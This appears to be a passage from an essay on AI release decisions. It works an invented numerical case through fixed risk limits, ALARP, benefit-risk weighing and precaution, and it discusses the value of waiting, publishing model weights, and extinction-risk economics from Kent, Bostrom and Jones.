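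If the company uses the mean, the expected harm is about $3.37 billion a year without the safeguard and $0.34 billion with it. Under the fixed limit, the company can't release the model, because even with the safeguard the probability is about 1 in 3,000, or 34 times the limit. Under ALARP, the probability is above the upper limit without the safeguard (1 in 300) but below it with the safeguard (1 in 3,000). The safeguard now prevents about ten times as much harm as it costs, so the company may release the model with it. Weighing now requires the safeguard too, because releasing the model would bring a net loss of $1.37 billion a year without it and a net benefit of $1.36 billion with it.

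| Yearly probability before the safeguard | Fixed limit | ALARP | Benefit-risk weighing | Net benefit without / with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Release | Release | Release | $2.00bn / $1.70bn |
| 1 in 10,000 (best estimate) | Release with safeguard | Release with safeguard | Release | $1.90bn / $1.69bn |
| 1 in 300 (mean) | No release | Release with safeguard | Release with safeguard | −$1.37bn / $1.36bn |
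| 1 in 100 | No release | Release with safeguard, exactly at the upper limit | Release with safeguard | −$8.00bn / $0.70bn |

ALARP requires the safeguard when the probability is above 1 in 30,000, while weighing requires it only above 1 in 3,000. This tenfold gap is the disproportion factor. The criteria differ even more on when to forbid the release. The fixed limit forbids it above 1 in 10,000, ALARP above 1 in 100, and weighing above about 1 in 59.

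The fourth criterion, comparison with what exists, depends instead on how the model's risk compares with that of a reference model. Suppose that the new model gives attackers half as much help as a rival's model, and that the same attackers would use either. The new model is then safer whether its true probability of catastrophe is 1 in a million or 1 in 100. The criterion can therefore be applied when nobody knows the absolute risk, but it could also approve a model with a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe because the rival's chance was 1 in 50.

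### Which probability counts?

A company that weighs benefits against expected harm should use the mean, because expected harm is an average over every possibility. The best estimate leaves out the one-in-three chance that the probability is 1 in 100. The $1.90 billion figure therefore comes from misapplying the criterion, which is easy to do because staff naturally report the figure they find most credible.

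The mean also has a weakness, which is that it depends heavily on the weight given to the highest of the three probabilities. About 99% of the mean comes from that one. Staff who gave 1 in 100 a weight of only 3%, and split the rest equally between the other two, would still have to install the safeguard. It may be impossible to know whether the right weight is 3% or 0.3%.

With a fixed limit, the company or regulator can choose which probability to compare with it. If the company uses the best estimate, it releases the model with the safeguard and accepts a one-in-three chance that the true risk is 100 times the limit. If it uses the upper end of the range, it holds the model back, even though there is a two-in-three chance that the release would have been within the limit. Koessler and colleagues describe this as choosing the ratio of missed dangers to false alarms. They suggest a larger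 safety margin for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse.

An upper bound on a risk is different from an estimate of it, as a dispute among physicists showed. Some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would consume the Earth. Two teams derived upper bounds, one from the survival of the Moon and the other from the observed rate of exploding stars. The second team's main bound was 1 in 50 million over the ten years of the experiment.

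Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this bound still allows up to 120 expected deaths, because the catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth. The first team's most conservative bound allows 60,000. The second team also wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, but its bound allows a high probability that the collider would destroy the Earth in that time.

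The true risk could have been far below either bound, or zero. A bound can show that a risk is within a fixed limit, but a company that used it as the probability when weighing the risk might greatly overstate the expected harm.

### Who has to prove it?

In the invented case, nobody can rule out a risk of 1 in a million or a risk of 1 in 100. If the company has to prove that the risk is within the fixed limit, it can't, and the model stays unreleased. If a regulator instead has to prove, from the same evidence, that the risk exceeds the same limit, it can't either, and the company can release the model without the safeguard.

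Under ALARP, the operator has to install a safeguard unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk reduction. Here the company would have to show that the probability is below 1 in 30,000. It can't, so it has to install the safeguard. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers in safety-critical fields often have to show before deployment that they can't reasonably reduce the risk further. Weighing benefits against risks doesn't by itself determine who has the burden of proof. American drug law puts it on the manufacturer, but an AI company that weighs its own benefits and risks doesn't have to convince anyone else.

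The burden of proof also affects a company's incentive to study its model's risks. A company that must prove its model safe has a reason to pay for research, because it can't release the model without evidence. That reason disappears if the company may release the model unless someone proves it dangerous, since it doesn't need the research and the results might count against release.

Kent's account of the first atomic bomb suggests why people with no stake in the result need to check both the limit and the evidence. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above 3 in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The scientists' written analysis contains no such estimate, and Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, later suggested that Compton had made up the figure on the spot. Kent wants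 society to agree on acceptable bounds before anyone proposes a risky experiment, with experts who have no stake in the experiment taking part in the debate.

### Is it worth waiting for better evidence?

Suppose that a year of research would reveal which of the three probabilities is true. Under weighing, the company's best choice today is to release the model with the safeguard, for a net benefit of $1.36 billion a year. If it knew the true probability, its net benefit would be $2.00 billion, $1.90 billion or $0.70 billion a year, depending on which one it was. The average is $1.53 billion, so the knowledge is worth about $170 million a year.

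Delaying the release for a year would cost the full $1.36 billion, which the company would take eight years to recover. Few models stay in use that long. The company should therefore release the model with the safeguard and do the research in the meantime, because it would not regret the release whatever the research found.

Under the fixed limit, applied to the mean, the same research is worth much more. The company can't release the model now, but there is a two-in-three chance that the research would let it do so. The expected gain is

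($2.00 billion + $1.69 billion + $0) ÷ 3 ≈ $1.23 billion a year

These calculations assume that research changes only what people know, but it can also make the model safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares deciding when to launch a superintelligence to deciding when to have heart surgery. A patient might wait for a better surgeon but could die of the disease first. In Bostrom's models, people keep dying of ordinary causes until someone launches a superintelligence that could prevent most of those deaths, while safety research lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone.

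The best delay in these models is longest when safety research advances at a moderately slow pace. A short wait removes most of the risk if research advances very quickly, and waiting usually achieves little if it hardly advances. The best delay is usually under ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow.

Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so the tests easily identify a very dangerous system but barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even with such weak tests, deciding in advance how to respond to the results is better than setting a fixed launch date. Bostrom warns that this works only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

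### Publishing the weights

The case for releasing a model and studying it afterwards depends on the company being able to withdraw it. A company can't withdraw weights it has published, so later evidence of danger comes too late for it to recall the model.

Suppose that publishing the weights would raise the model's benefits to $5 billion a year, because anyone could adapt it, but would make the safeguard useless. Subtracting the mean harm of $3.37 billion leaves a net benefit of $1.63 billion a year. That is more than the $1.36 billion from keeping the weights private and using the safeguard, so a simple weighing of benefits against harms favours publishing immediately. Over ten years, the net benefit would be $16.3 billion.

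The company could instead keep the weights private for a year while it does the research. It would then publish them if the probability turned out to be 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000, and keep them private if it was 1 in 100. The later years would bring an average of

($5.00 billion + $4.90 billion + $0.70 billion) ÷ 3 ≈ $3.53 billion

Nine such years and the first year at $1.36 billion add up to $33.2 billion, about twice as much as publishing immediately.

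If the research fails, the company loses $270 million (the difference between $1.63 billion and $1.36 billion) but can still publish. Success is worth about $17 billion, so waiting is worthwhile if the research has even a 1 in 60 chance of settling the matter. Comparing only "publish" with "don't publish" leaves out the option of waiting.

Google DeepMind's framework allows the benefits of publishing weights to justify weaker security, but it doesn't specify whether the company must first consider what it could learn by waiting. An assessor using a fixed limit or ALARP could make a similar mistake by judging only the first year's risk. The company can stop a hosted model after that year, but it can't recall published weights. If the risk of a catastrophe stays at 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of one over ten years is about 1 in 1,000.

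Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. If a model would save lives, people who died during the delay could not benefit from it later. But a company would need evidence that this particular release would save those lives and that hosting the model instead would not.

### Deciding without probabilities

If staff can't say how plausible each of the three probabilities is, they can't calculate a mean. Ziosi and colleagues say that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to such uncertainty and to harms that are hard to quantify. They mention *robust decision making*, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Planners test each option against many plausible futures and look for an option that does reasonably well across them.

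In the invented case, releasing the model with the safeguard is the robust choice. Its worst result in the table is a net benefit of $0.70 billion, compared with a loss of $8 billion for releasing the model without the safeguard and zero for not releasing it. It also has the lowest maximum *regret*, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one in a given future. Its maximum regret is $0.30 billion, which the company would waste on the safeguard if the probability were 1 in a million. The maximum is $8.70 billion for releasing without the safeguard and about $2 billion for not releasing.

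The answer changes if someone adds a fourth possibility, that the probability is 1 in 10. Releasing the model with the safeguard would then have an expected loss of $8.3 billion a year, and not releasing it would be best on both tests. So people who use robust methods don't have to argue about how plausible each future is, but they do have to argue about which futures are plausible enough to include. Ziosi and colleagues report that these methods remain largely untested for frontier AI.

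Precautionary rules let governments act before the evidence is conclusive. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article on international duties to regulate AI, quotes the European Commission's view that a proportionate level of protection "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". An EU court has interpreted precaution as giving public health and safety precedence over economic interests. The article also argues that the Anti-Catastrophe Principle of the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein would justify regulating AI now because the worst case is so bad. Sunstein still wants governments to choose the cheapest ways of reducing a risk.

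In the invented case, a mild version of precaution would require the safeguard without waiting for proof. A stronger version would require the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of any release is the $1 trillion catastrophe, so this rule would forbid release even if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in a billion. Applied consistently, the rule would forbid most new technologies.

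Another objection is that caution can be dangerous. A model that might help someone start an epidemic might also help stop one, so a rule based only on worst cases can forbid both releasing the model and holding it back. Precaution works best when one option clearly has the worse possible outcome and the alternative sacrifices little. A safeguard costing $300 million meets these conditions when the possible loss is $1 trillion, but it is less clear that a halt to all AI development does.

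### When everyone could die

The invented catastrophe costs $1 trillion, which is large but limited. American agencies routinely use a value of about $10 million or more for each life, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people now alive, the loss at that value would be $80,000 trillion. On the best estimate, with the safeguard in place, the expected harm would be

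$80,000 trillion × 1/100,000 = $800 billion a year

That is 400 times the model's benefits, so weighing harms against benefits now rules out the release. It would allow the release with the safeguard only if the probability beforehand was below about 1 in 5 million. The fixed limit of 1 in 100,000 is now the more permissive criterion, because it doesn't depend on how many people would die.

When a weighing includes a very large possible loss, a model's other benefits and drawbacks make no difference to the result, because the estimated loss can grow much more than anyone can lower the estimated probability. Counting future generations might multiply the loss by thousands or millions, but no test could show that the probability was a million times lower to compensate.

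Shulman and Thornley object to using such a calculation for public policy. They argue that the case based on future generations demands too much, because it would require reducing the risk of extinction even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices, and democratic governments can't adopt such a policy. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

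Regulators can make a fixed limit stricter as the number of deaths rises. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Dutch limit for nuclear accidents is 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths and falls with the square of the number killed, so for 1,000 deaths it is 1 in a billion a year. Extended to 8 billion deaths, far beyond its intended use, the formula gives about 1 in 6 × 10²² a year. Kent uses a comparison with radiation policy to set a less extreme limit for human extinction. Even on assumptions that tolerate a lot of risk and ignore future generations, his limit is about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.

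No record of safe operation could support such numbers. The first Brookhaven team argued instead that established theory ruled out a catastrophe. AI developers have no comparable theory, so such a limit would effectively ban any model that might plausibly cause extinction.

ALARP doesn't ease the problem if the severity of a catastrophe is infinite. The test divides the cost of a safeguard by the value of the harm it prevents. If that value is infinite, the ratio is zero for every safeguard that reduces the risk at all, so no cost is ever disproportionate. Feakins and colleagues observe that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite. They suggest that ALARP helps because an operator may go ahead once further reductions would be grossly disproportionate, but they don't explain how this would work.

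A very large finite loss leads to much the same result. If $80,000 trillion is at stake, the safeguard in the example prevents $7.2 trillion of expected harm a year on the best estimate. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to pay up to $72 trillion a year for it, more than half of the world's yearly output.

Even when the harm is treated as infinitely severe, ALARP lets an operator who has done everything possible to reduce the risk continue, as long as the risk is below the upper limit. But it leaves the hardest decision, how much risk is too much, to whoever sets that limit.

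The decision also depends on whether holding the model back counts as a safeguard. In the original $1 trillion case, using the mean, holding back a model that already has the safeguard would give up $1.70 billion a year to prevent $0.34 billion of expected harm. If holding back counts, a disproportion factor of 10 would require the company to do it, because the sacrifice is only about 5 times the harm prevented.

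### Growth against extinction

The swamping argument depends on the benefits being small compared with everyone's lives, but many AI developers expect enormous benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models how much risk of extinction these could justify. In the simplest version of the model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a constant chance each year of killing everyone, and society chooses how long to run it.

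Another year of AI brings more consumption but puts the value of everyone's remaining life at risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. Jones finds that society should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is now about 6. If the risk is 1% a year, the right side is 10, and society should run the AI until the left side reaches 10.

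How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with a curvature parameter. At a value of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The left side then rises from 6 to 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and means accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a value of 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. At a value of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

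The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the right side is 5, which is already below 6, so society shouldn't run the AI at all. Jones made up both figures for illustration, and both are within his range of uncertainty.

In a second version, the risk occurs only once, when society adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| Curvature | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and death rates halved |
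|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does, because wellbeing has a ceiling. Longer lives justify much more risk, because their benefit is in the same units as the risk of dying and so doesn't lose value as people get richer. For example, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

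Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption, a curvature of 2 and no medical progress, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves death rates, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the many people who live later would also have longer lives.

Jones says the model isn't meant to determine whether to shut down AI. It leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would consider extinction much worse. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of model, warns that a single parameter describes both how people spread consumption over time and how much existential risk humanity would accept. These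 preferences could easily differ, since someone who is patient about money might still accept a high risk of extinction.

Houlden (2024) extends *The A.I. Dilemma* to include some of the missing considerations, including pauses and growth that doesn't come from AI. Houlden's original results on pausing were affected by a programming error. In the corrected results, pausing is best in some cases that the first version missed.

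Jones's 2025 paper assumes that society will build the AI and calculates how much society should spend to reduce the danger. For a person whose life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, and that amount exceeds annual economic output per person in the United States. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of national output each year is justified even if the welfare of future generations is ignored. In his baseline case, the best amount is about 16%. Spending isn't worthwhile if the risk is low and the safeguards don't work well. This result is more useful to companies than the maximum acceptable risks in his earlier paper, because it supports paying for safeguards across a wide range of assumptions about the danger.

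### Who counts, and who agreed?

Bostrom reaches a far higher acceptable risk than Jones usually does. He considers only people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left, and assumes that a superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, the launch increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

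which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 years instead of 40, the same calculation would give a maximum of 33%.

The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. If people can wait for the risk to fall, launching at that risk may be much worse than waiting, even though it beats never launching. Bostrom's other models show this, and in them somewhat more caution is best if people value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries.

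In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and consent. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in return for a life of 1,000 years. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, sick and poor have more reason to favour an early launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

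Kent's maximum of 1 in 10¹⁵ a year and Bostrom's 97% apply to much the same harm. They differ so much mainly because Kent compares the risk with existing safety policy, while Bostrom weighs it against a chance of escaping death from old age. A company that weighs benefits against extinction could therefore justify almost any decision by choosing which benefits to count.

Even if AI as a whole could bring benefits as large as those Bostrom discusses, a single release would bring only a small part of them. If a company excuses its model's danger because a rival would soon create the same danger, it must also accept that the rival would soon deliver the same cures. Its own release may then add only a few months of earlier access, which is far too little to justify the risks that Jones and Bostrom discuss.
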